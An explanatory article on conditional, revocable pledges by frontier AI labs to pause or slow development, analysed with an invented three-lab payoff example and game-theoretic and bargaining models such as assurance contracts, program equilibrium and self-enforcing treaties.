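# Conditional and revocable commitments in agreements to pause or slow AI development

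## What a conditional, revocable pledge to pause consists of

A conditional pledge to pause AI development is a promise by an AI company or government to temporarily stop a specified kind of AI work once a specified condition is met. A pledge to slow down has the same form but limits the pace of the work instead. Pledgers usually keep the right to withdraw, either freely or on grounds named in advance, which makes the pledge revocable. Most of the debate concerns frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Individuals can also make such pledges, and one proposal is for AI researchers to pledge to walk out.

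Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, and in 2026 the labs' own staff and executives took up the idea. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly. Leading figures at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI have said they support slowing down, according to New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), though they disagree about how to do it. Any of these labs could in theory slow down on its own at any time, but, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out, the industry's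 proposals depend on several companies acting together and to some extent on government.

### Why a lab that wants to slow down may not do so alone

If a lab's leaders are convinced that slower progress would be safer and they stop alone, their company alone loses sales and its lead, while safety improves only a little because rivals keep training models. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* made this argument, saying that one lab can pause immediately but that the main effect would be to change which company is in front. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

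Labs sometimes slow down a little on their own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. He said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, but for now the gap between the two figures suggests roughly how much further a lab will go if its rivals have to wait too.

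A small invented example, used again in later sections, makes the problem exact. Three labs, A, B and C, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each lab that pauses makes a disaster less likely, which raises every lab's payoff by 4 units, including its own. Pausing also lowers its own payoff by 6 units. If all three continue, each gets 0. The payoffs to lab A are as follows, and those to B and C follow the same rule.

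| How many of the other two pause | A's payoff if it pauses | A's payoff if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 |
| One | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 |
| Both | 12 − 6 = 6 | 8 |

In every row A does 2 units better by continuing, because its own pause gains it 4 and loses it 6. It therefore continues whatever it expects B and C to do. B and C reason the same way, so all three continue and each ends up with 0, when a joint pause would have given each 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has one choice that is best for it whatever the others do, but when all of them make that choice, all are worse off than they could have been. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the labs' actual position.

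Equal payoffs are a simplification that some of the companies would reject. If the benefit stays at 4 per pausing lab but some labs lose more by pausing than others, a lab that loses less than 4 would pause alone. A lab that loses more than 12 would turn down even a joint pause, since three pauses together are worth only 12 to it. Labs in between face the dilemma. Companies behind the leaders say in effect that they would lose a great deal by pausing. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told New England Public Media that its model was about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that in a freeze whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market. Such a lab would have a reason to refuse even if it were sure its rivals would pause.

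Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a payoff table of this kind for two rivals, in which racing is the better choice for each whatever the other does, and then rejects it. It argues that racing is against a party's own interest because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. In the three-lab example, this would mean raising the 4 above 6, and every lab would then pause without any agreement.

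Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more graded answer with a mathematical model of two firms that can change speed at any moment. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the more advanced firm's capabilities get further ahead of what safety research can handle. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own). When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but holding back is. In the middle range both are equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

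That middle range resembles a different game, the stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The difference matters for pledges because a lab in a stag hunt needs only assurance that the others will pause, whereas a lab in a prisoner's dilemma is still tempted to continue after they have paused. Labs say they would slow down if their rivals did, which is consistent with either game. But Anthropic described the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause as "enormous", which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and the example uses that harder case.

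### "I will if you will"

The worst outcome in the table is the −2 for a lab that pauses alone. A lab can rule it out by promising to pause if, and only if, B and C pause. If they refuse, it loses nothing. AI Lab Watch, a site that lists AI companies' commitments, recommended this form of promise for any step that would be good if all frontier labs took it but would be ineffective and put a lab at a disadvantage if it acted alone. It added that a lab should explain how it could be assured that the others were doing the same. Anthropic made a roughly similar offer in its June essay, saying it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

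Making the promise conditional protects a lab from being left alone at the start. It does nothing by itself about the 8 units that a lab can get by continuing while the other two pause. The detailed terms of a pledge have to deal with that temptation. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A fuller list has seven elements, and this invented pledge contains them all:

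> Lab A will not start a training run larger than its largest so far. The promise takes effect once any lab's model can carry out a month of AI research without human help, provided that labs A, B and C have all signed this text by 31 March. Inspectors with access to each lab's computing records will check every month that the signatories are keeping their word. The pause ends after twelve months unless the signatories renew it. A signatory may leave earlier, on 30 days' written notice, if a company outside the agreement releases a more capable model than any signatory has. The signatories will together choose a panel of three to decide whether each of these conditions is met.

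### The seven elements

The first part of the pledge is the act promised, which is narrow in the sample text. Lab A gives up larger training runs but may keep refining and selling its existing models. Real proposals differ widely. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry should slow down, but called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". The wording also determines how easily a lab can keep to the letter of its promise while carrying on much as before. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches objected in a sceptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, that the company itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research.

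The promise binds only once its condition is met. A danger condition concerns the technology, as with the model that can do a month of research unaided. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's idea of checkpoints, which work this way. Once a model reaches a set level of capability, its developer would have to show evidence of particular safety properties before taking it further. A reciprocity condition concerns what others do, here whether B and C sign. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now may still agree on what they would do if a given warning sign appeared, and a danger condition lets them sign the same text. But it doesn't protect a lab from having to pause alone when the sign appears. A reciprocity condition does, but without a danger condition as well, the pause begins as soon as enough labs have joined, whether or not the technology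 is yet dangerous enough to warrant one.

The activation threshold is the number of parties that must join before the pledge takes effect. The sample pledge needs all three signatures. With a threshold of two, A and B could begin without C, and in the example they would get 2 each while C continued and got 8. C would then be a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without restraining itself. Requiring everyone to join prevents this, but it also gives each lab a veto. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's June offer for this reason, predicting that some rival would always refuse and that Anthropic would never have to act on the offer.

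Verification, by which each party checks on the others, is harder for AI than for most weapons because, as Anthropic noted, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Amodei proposed that each frontier lab give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, including desks, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Evaluators inside the building could see whether a large run had begun, which outsiders currently cannot. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see when training started.

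The sample pledge has a signing deadline and an expiry date. The offer lapses unless all three labs sign by 31 March. If they do, the pause expires at its twelve-month limit, when they are all free to resume without anyone having withdrawn. A pledge can have either date without the other. A lab can leave the offer open and wait for its rivals to act if there is no signing deadline, while a pledge with no expiry date requires someone to declare the pause over. Anthropic's delay to its next model was partly open-ended, since the company planned to start in January but said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

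The terms of withdrawal set the grounds on which a party may leave early and the notice it must give. The sample allows early withdrawal only if an outsider has overtaken the signatories. A looser text might let a lab leave whenever it judged its interests to be at risk, which is close to letting it leave at will. A pledge also has a revocation cost, which is what a lab loses by withdrawing, such as money it has deposited, its reputation or the others' cooperation. A lab with an unlimited right to leave may still stay if it would lose enough by leaving.

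Finally, someone has to decide whether a condition holds, because it takes judgement to tell whether a capability threshold has been reached or a rival has really stopped. If each lab decides for itself, a lab that wants to continue can find that the danger has not arrived, or that a competitor has cheated. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that the company calling for a slower pace was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A joint panel could decide instead, as in the sample pledge, or a government regulator could. As of June 2026, no body had the standing to call a pause, and there was no agreed threshold or way to confirm that rivals had stopped, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

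### Leaving openly and leaving in secret

A lab can withdraw from a pause openly by announcing that it is leaving, which frees the other labs to resume. It can also cheat by secretly training models while still claiming to pause.

In the three-lab example, a lab loses by withdrawing openly but gains by cheating in secret. Suppose all three labs have paused, so each is getting 6. If A gives notice and leaves, and B and C resume at the same time, all three go back to 0 and A loses 6 units from the first day. If A instead resumes in secret while B and C go on pausing, they get 2 each and A gets 8, which is 2 more than before, for as long as nobody notices. On these numbers, no lab would use an exit clause unless its circumstances had changed, for instance because a company outside the agreement was taking its customers and the cost of pausing had risen from 6 to more than 12.

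A right to leave openly therefore threatens a joint pause less than it may seem to, provided the others learn of the departure in time to respond. The 30 days' notice is meant to give them that time. If A could leave without notice, it would gain its 8 units until B and C restarted their own work, and an open withdrawal would start to benefit A in the way a hidden one does.

Notice periods do not help when a lab gives no notice. In that case, the speed of detection matters most. Fudenberg and Koh added to their model a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can observe it. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and makes it harder for the two to sustain a slower pace.

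## Game theory: when a pledge that binds only if others join gets signed

A joint pause takes effect only if enough labs sign up to it. Suppose that A, B and C in the three-lab example decide at the same time whether to sign. If the number of signatures reaches the activation threshold, every signatory pauses and keeps its word. Otherwise, all three continue development. The table shows C's payoffs when the pledge needs three signatures and when it needs two.

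| How many of the other two sign | Three needed: C signs | Three needed: C refuses | Two needed: C signs | Two needed: C refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

### Two signatures or three

When the pledge binds only if all three sign, C's choice matters only if A and B have both signed. C then gets 6 by signing and 0 by refusing. In the other rows there is no pause, and C gets 0 either way. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better. C can no longer get the earlier 8 units by continuing while the other two pause.

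When two signatures are enough, C should sign if exactly one other lab has signed, since it gets 2 instead of 0. If both others have signed, C does better by free riding, since it gets 8 instead of 6. So two labs sign and one stays out. It could be any of the three, and each would prefer to be the one that stays out.

With either threshold, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to sign. A lab that expects the other two to refuse gains nothing by signing, because one signature does not start a pause. A threshold of one would be worse still, since a lone signatory would have to pause and would get −2.

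In this example, the threshold also caps the number of signatories. Once enough labs have signed to start the pause, another lab that joins gives up 6 units to gain 4. With a threshold of two, therefore, at most two labs will sign, even if all three would have accepted a joint pause.

That favours requiring everyone to sign, unless one of the labs is unwilling. Suppose C gives up 13 units if it pauses, rather than 6, and so would refuse even a joint pause. If the pledge requires all three signatures, A and B gain nothing, whereas with a threshold of two they would gain 2 units each.

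Which threshold is better depends on the probability p that C refuses. If all three labs must sign, A and B can each expect 6 × (1 − p). If two are enough and A and B are the two, each gets 2 for certain. They should therefore prefer to require all three signatures unless p is above two-thirds. But the average number of labs that pause is 3 × (1 − p) under the first rule and 2 under the second, so the lower threshold produces more pausing once p passes one-third. When p is between one-third and two-thirds, A and B have a reason to insist on C's signature even though this reduces pausing on average.

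### Refunds, and bonuses for signing

Economists have studied the same problem in paying for public goods such as flood defences, which protect everyone nearby whether or not they paid. In an assurance contract, people promise money but pay only if the promises reach a target. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a version in which neighbours offer whatever they like towards a streetlight and get their money back if the total is too small.

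Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. If both offer nothing, neither can gain by offering more, because one neighbour would have to pay the full 1 for something worth 0.6 to them. This is the no-signature equilibrium again, with money in place of signatures. Bagnoli and Lipman argued that sensible people would not end up there. Nobody should offer more than 0.6, so an offer of 0.4 or less is sure to fail, and neither neighbour has a reason to make one. Bagnoli and Lipman ruled out such choices and also required that each person's choice still make sense if the others occasionally make mistakes. In the only equilibria left, the neighbours pay for the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs.

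By the same reasoning, if the pledge binds only when all three labs sign, C should sign if it sees any chance that A and B will. But Bagnoli and Lipman assumed that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light. They warned that people who are unsure of this may offer too little.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, was more worried about the bad equilibrium, in which the project fails because people expect it to. In his example, a town needs a dike, and the mayor promises to start work only if everyone agrees to help. If agreeing takes any money or effort, even a walk to the town hall, anyone who expects someone else to refuse does better to stay home.

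Signing a pause pledge would also place burdens on a lab, such as legal work and awkward questions from investors. If signing lowers C's payoff by 1 unit whether or not the pause happens, C should sign only if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that both others will. If A and B decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each must be more than 41 per cent likely to do so. If there are ten labs with the same payoffs and all must sign, each of the other nine must be more than 68 per cent likely to sign. A unanimous pledge is therefore more fragile when there are more labs.

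Tabarrok's solution was to pay the people who had agreed to a contract if it failed. He called this a dominant assurance contract, and in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) he also calls it the refund bonus mechanism. An organiser offers each of N people the same deal. If at least K accept, those who accepted each pay a set price and the organiser provides the public good. If fewer accept, the organiser pays a bonus to each person who did.

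In the three-lab example, suppose that signing is free again and that a government or foundation promises each signatory a bonus of 1 unit if the threshold is missed. If all three must sign, C gets 6 by signing when A and B both sign, 1 by signing in any other case, and 0 by refusing. Signing is now strictly better for C whatever it expects the others to do. The same is true for A and B, so the no-signature equilibrium disappears. All three sign, which meets the threshold, so the sponsor pays nothing. In this version the bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds any cost of signing.

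If only two signatures are needed, the bonus still removes the equilibrium in which no lab signs, because a lab that signed alone would collect 1. But the third lab stays out, since it gets 8 by free riding and would get 6 by signing. The bonus means labs need not fear signing in vain, but only the higher threshold removes the incentive to free ride.

The bonus also can't win over a lab that would lose by pausing. If pausing costs C 13 and A and B have signed, C would start the pause by signing and end up with −1, but would get 0 by refusing. A larger bonus wouldn't change C's choice, because the sponsor pays only when the pause fails. A and B would collect their bonuses and nobody would pause. To change C's mind, the sponsor would have to pay it for pausing.

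The bonus also becomes expensive when the organiser does not know how much people value the good. Tabarrok worked out a case in which those values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, ignoring the cost of providing the good. With a large group, the most profitable contract requires about half of the people to accept, succeeds about half the time, and needs a bonus roughly as large as the price. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum. A sponsor dealing with a few frontier labs has fewer parties to investigate, though each has reasons to hide how much it would lose from a pause.

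Slowdowns raise a further difficulty because they come in degrees. Bagnoli and Lipman illustrated this with a second streetlight. Suppose the first light is worth 1 to each of two neighbours and the second is worth 0.7, while one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth buying, but at least one neighbour must offer more than 1 to cover them. If that neighbour cuts the offer by 1, there is still enough money for the first light, so the neighbour saves 1 and loses only the second light, worth 0.7. Their solution was to collect money in rounds, one light at a time, and to stop if any round fell short.

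Amodei recommended an industry-wide wait before labs use new models in AI research. If one lab's choice of a shorter wait reduced the common wait only slightly, each lab would be tempted to choose a shorter one. The labs could instead start with a 30-day wait that takes effect only if every lab signs, then vote on each extension, which would also have to be approved unanimously.

### When each lab waits for the other

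If A and B each promise to pause if the other pauses, they both keep their promises whether both pause or neither does. Anthropic's June offer has this form. Every lab could make the same offer and honour it without any of them pausing.

Some conditional promises cannot be kept together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Two labs that each promised to release their next model a month after the other would have the same problem.

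Two parties can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once if each makes its promise depend on what the other has committed to, which is settled before anyone acts. Tennenholtz (2004) showed this in *Program Equilibrium* for players who act through computer programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He proposed one that cooperates if the two programs are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else meets defection and does no better than if both had defected, so neither gains by switching.

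For the three labs, the program would be "pause if all three programs are identical, otherwise continue". If all submit it, each gets 6. If C submits something else, A and B continue and C can get no more than 0. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traced the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard. One stray character would stop two programs from matching, even if both owners wanted to cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offered a more robust alternative.

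Kalai and colleagues extended the approach to other commitment devices, including contracts and hired agents. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce hires a lawyer known to be either flexible or tough. Tough lawyers always fight, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and fight everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they settle.

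An ordinary contract can do the same job. Kalai and colleagues described an estate agent's office with a stack of different contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The sample pledge in the previous section avoids circularity in the same way, because Lab A's promise depends on B and C having signed the same text. No lab has to stop work first, and each can check the signatures before it stops.

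Their main result is the commitment folk theorem. For any two-player game with a finite number of moves, they constructed a set of devices that can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other tried to give it as little as possible. Players can also choose not to commit. They noted that the same technique extends to more than two players. Tennenholtz had proved a narrower version for programs.

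In the three-lab example, the worst A and B can do to C is to continue, which leaves C with 0. Suitable commitment devices could therefore sustain a joint pause that gives each lab 6. They could also sustain a pause by A and B alone, which gives those two labs 2 each and C 8, or no pause at all. The theorem shows that a joint pause is possible, but not that the labs would choose it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that parties need to coordinate on one of the many possible agreements, and suggested that they could do so through non-binding talks beforehand.

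### What the theorems assume

Both results require binding commitments. A player that has submitted a program or hired a lawyer cannot change its mind after seeing what the other side chose. A revocable pledge is weaker. A right to leave openly does limited damage if the other signatories resume development at once, but a lab that can secretly ignore its pledge has not made the kind of commitment these results require.

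The other requirement is that each side can read the other's commitment and that the commitment determines what happens. Anyone can read a published pledge, but signing one does not control a lab's computers the way the program in Tennenholtz's setting chooses the player's move. Verification therefore has to connect the pledge to what the lab does. Kalai and colleagues left open what commitment devices can achieve when the other side can see them only in part, and reported that earlier work on hidden instructions to agents had reached conflicting answers.

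Private information also causes trouble, because a lab may not know how close its rivals are to a more capable model or how much they would lose from a pause. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the theory to players with private information, but covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that let a player reveal private information only under certain conditions. For instance, lab A could let lab B see the results of its latest training run only if B did the same.

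### Why treaties that anyone can leave stay small

Courts can sometimes enforce a contract between companies, but no court can force a government to keep a treaty, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay. Barrett used two models to study such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, he worked through an example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem.

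Every country benefits from the total cut in pollution, Q, and bears the cost of its own cut, q. Its net benefit is 10Q − 0.125q². A country outside the treaty cuts 40, which maximizes its own net benefit. In a treaty with k members, each member cuts 40k, which maximizes the members' combined net benefit.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
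| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. If all ten countries belong, a country that leaves raises its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. If four belong, leaving raises it from 5,600 to 6,200. If three belong, a country gets 4,600 whether it leaves or stays, and Barrett assumed that it would stay. The stable treaty therefore has three members. It raises the countries' combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, and this increase is about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

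The treaty stays small because the penalty for leaving is weak. When one of ten members leaves, the other nine still find it worthwhile to cut 360 each, down from 400, and the country that left enjoys most of the benefit without the cost. In the three-lab example, the same logic leads two labs to pause. If A leaves a joint pause, B and C still prefer to pause, which gives them 2 each and A 8. If B then leaves too, C will not pause alone, and B's payoff falls from 2 to 0. The labs therefore reach the same outcome without a threshold as they would with a threshold of two.

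Barrett found that how many countries join a treaty depends on the formula for costs and benefits. For one type of formula, anywhere from none to all of the countries might join, but when many countries shared the problem, large treaties were stable only if full cooperation would have brought little benefit. He found a similar pattern in his second model, in which countries face the same choice repeatedly and must not prefer to call off a punishment once someone has cheated. In one set of the FAO report's calculations, lowering the cost of cutting pollution raised the largest number of countries that could sustain full cooperation from 67 to 102, but it also reduced the gains from cooperating by more than half for any given number of countries. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concluded that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 is a small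 number for others.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including identical countries in the worked example, and Barrett cautioned that they might not hold if the models changed. He was more optimistic about problems involving only a few countries, where a treaty could both last and achieve a great deal. The frontier labs are closer to this case, although the three-lab example shows that even a small group can lose a member.

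One reply to Barrett is that countries can add a minimum-participation clause, which is another name for an activation threshold. If the treaty lapses unless all ten countries belong, a country that stays out gets 3,800 instead of 32,600, so it does better to join and get 20,000. In the worked example, the clause raises membership from three countries to ten without fines or trade sanctions.

The clause works only if the countries would let the treaty lapse. If one refuses to join, the other nine can get 16,600 each by signing a new treaty with a minimum of nine, or 3,800 each by giving up. A country that expects them to sign the new treaty will stay out to get 32,600. A and B face the same temptation if C refuses to sign a pledge that needs all three labs, because they can still get 2 each by pausing without C. C has reason to refuse only if it expects them to settle for two signatures.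 Requiring all three is therefore most effective when A and B cannot easily lower the threshold after the signing deadline.

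## Bargaining theory: commitments that can be withdrawn at a cost, and deadlines

A and B would be more likely to get C to sign if they could make it impossible for themselves to settle for a two-party agreement. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling built a theory on this kind of move, arguing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

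His main example is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that $16,000 is his limit won't persuade a seller who knows what the house is worth to him. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

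Schelling pointed out two weaknesses in this tactic. The seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The seller can also use the tactic himself. If he has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

### Committing to a demand and committing to an act

A lab can commit to a demand, such as "we will pause only if we may finish our current training run first", so that it faces a penalty if it accepts worse terms. This helps the lab get better terms but makes it more likely that the talks will end without an agreement. A lab can also commit to pausing, so that it faces a penalty if it carries on training. That penalty gives the other labs a reason to trust it.

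Schelling called the second kind of commitment a promise, and said that parties need one whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat. He noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, since few people would lend to a company they could not sue. He also described a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but the two may find no way to make that promise believable. Lab A may sincerely want a three-lab pause, but B and C know that it would gain 2 units by continuing while they paused.

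An unconditional promise to pause could leave A pausing alone. Schelling used a two-player game to show that a party sometimes needs to make a promise and a threat together. "I will pause if you will" does this, since it also means "I will continue if you won't". In the three-lab example, the threat is already believable because continuing is A's best choice when the others refuse. Only the promise needs a penalty to make it believable, so the penalty should fall on a lab that continues after the others have paused.

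Some of Schelling's advice applies to the wording of a pause. He suggested tying a bargain to something visible when nobody can observe what matters, as employers do when they pay a salesman for sales rather than effort. A limit on the computing power used in a training run is easier to check than a ban on "capabilities research". He also recommended dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one instalment. Labs could similarly hand their chips to a custodian a tenth at a time.

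### When both sides dig in

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) formalizes Schelling's idea in a model where two sides can back down but do not know in advance what it will cost them. Each side announces a demand. If the demands are compatible, the sides have a deal. If not, each side privately learns its own cost of backing down and decides whether to hold firm, and both may find that cost too high to back down.

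*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyses a simpler version in which a negotiator who backs down loses either nothing or more than the whole prize. Suppose only A and B are negotiating, and a joint pause would be worth 100 units to them in total. The terms, such as how much computing power each may keep using, determine how they share those units. Each lab has a 30 per cent chance of getting stuck, meaning that its investors or government would react so badly to a retreat that it has to hold firm.

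Suppose B demands 50. If A also demands 50, each gets 50 for certain. The table shows what happens if A demands 70 instead. When both labs back down, they split the difference between their demands.

| Who is stuck | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, so both back down | 49% | 60 | 40 |
| Only A | 21% | 70 | 30 |
| Only B | 21% | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 54.6 | 36.4 |

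B does not know whether A is stuck. If B is free to retreat, it expects 37 from retreating and 35 from holding firm, so it retreats. A does better on average by demanding 70 than by accepting an even split, even though the demand creates a 9 per cent chance of no pause. B could make the same demand of A.

Dutta proved that if each side's chance of getting stuck with its demand, q, is below one-half, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse. A low q makes overreaching attractive because the other side will probably be able to give way. For any q there is also an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability q². If three labs made incompatible demands and each had a 30 per cent chance of getting stuck, the chance that at least two were stuck would be almost 22 per cent.

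Dutta was more optimistic about cases where the cost of retreating can be anything from zero to more than the prize is worth, and where both sides see the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. If both face the same uncertain cost, the talks never fail in equilibrium. His example of visible costs was the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, nobody knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by retreating, and the government backed down. A lab that lets its rivals see how much pressure it is under may therefore make negotiations less likely to fail.

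### A higher cost of retreat wins a larger share

If each side can withdraw its demand at a cost, and both know these costs from the start, the costs affect who gets the better deal. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, Muthoo (1996) found a single equilibrium under these assumptions. In it, a side's share rises with its marginal cost of retreat, which is the cost of giving up a little more.

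Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, obtained a similar result with a model that is easier to solve by hand. Suppose A and B again share 100 units. A loses a further 3 units for each unit it falls short of its demand, and B loses a further 1. If neither backs down, both get 0.

An even split does not last under these conditions. If B demands 50, A can demand 70. A will hold firm, because retreating to the 50 that B has left it would give it 50 − (3 × 20) = −10. B will retreat to the 30 that A has left it, because that gives it 30 − 20 = 10, and A gets 70. B cannot do the same to A, because B's cost of retreat is too low for it to prefer an impasse.

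A can also ask for too much. If it demands 80, B would get 20 − 30 = −10 by retreating, so B will hold firm as well, and both will get nothing. Dutta emphasised that a greedy demand makes it harder for the other side to give way.

His formula gives the range of splits that neither side can gain by departing from. With these costs, A gets between 60 and 80 units. If both sides lose 1 for each unit they concede, A gets between 33 and 67. Raising both costs by the same factor narrows the range. With costs of 300 for A and 100 for the other lab, A gets almost exactly 75, so the labs split the prize in nearly the same three-to-one ratio as their costs.

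This gives labs a reason to seek out pressure. A lab whose staff would resign over a bad deal can expect better terms, and so can one whose government has publicly ruled out concessions. Schelling observed the same tactic in wage talks, where union officials stirred up their members beforehand so that management would believe the officials could not accept less. But a lab that wins favourable terms this way is no more likely to keep to the pause afterwards, because the pressure makes it harder to concede during negotiations but no harder to cheat later.

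### Announcing a pause months ahead

Schelling's example of a buyer who gains by committing first doesn't explain why the buyer, rather than the seller, gets to do so. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, let both players announce plans and change them as often as they like, with a cost for each change. For games with two players and two possible actions, they found a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which each player's plan remains a best response to the other's at every point in the game.

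When the cost of changing plans starts low and rises as the deadline approaches, early announcements are cheap talk, meaning they cost nothing to make or abandon. A player becomes committed once changing plans would cost it more than it could gain, so announcements made after that point are binding.

Suppose labs A, B and C each announce in January that they will pause on 1 July. If A reversed its plan in January, it would lose half a unit of payoff through embarrassment. By April it would lose 1 unit, and by mid-June, after leasing out much of its computing power and moving its researchers to other projects, it would lose 3. A would gain 2 units by continuing while the others pause, so its announcement becomes binding some time between April and mid-June. Before then, B and C have learned only what A says it intends.

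The order in which the labs commit also matters. If B and C have tied themselves down by April and A has not, A can reverse its plan, lose 1 unit by doing so, and still come out 1 unit ahead. B and C should therefore avoid tying themselves down before A does, and A has the same reason to wait for them. The labs can solve this by committing together in small steps. They can also agree that if one lab reverses openly, the others may reverse without penalty, so that no lab gains by reversing openly.

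### Why agreement comes at the last minute

A signing deadline gives labs a reason to stop haggling, but it can also give them a reason to put off serious offers until the end. Fershtman and Seidmann (1993), in *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, studied negotiators who cannot accept an offer worse than one they have already rejected. For example, a chief executive who turned down a proposal in February would find it hard to explain to the board why the company took less in March. Fershtman and Seidmann found that two such negotiators wait until the deadline to agree if they are patient enough.

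A two-round example shows why. A and B are dividing 100 units, and A makes the first offer. If B rejects it, a coin toss decides which of them makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose A first offers 40. If B rejects that, it can no longer accept less than 40, so it gets 100 if it wins the toss and 40 if it loses. That averages 70, so B rejects the offer. If A offers 80, B can expect 90 by rejecting it. Any offer short of 100 only strengthens B's position in the last round. A therefore offers nothing and waits for the coin toss, which is worth an average of 50 to each of them.

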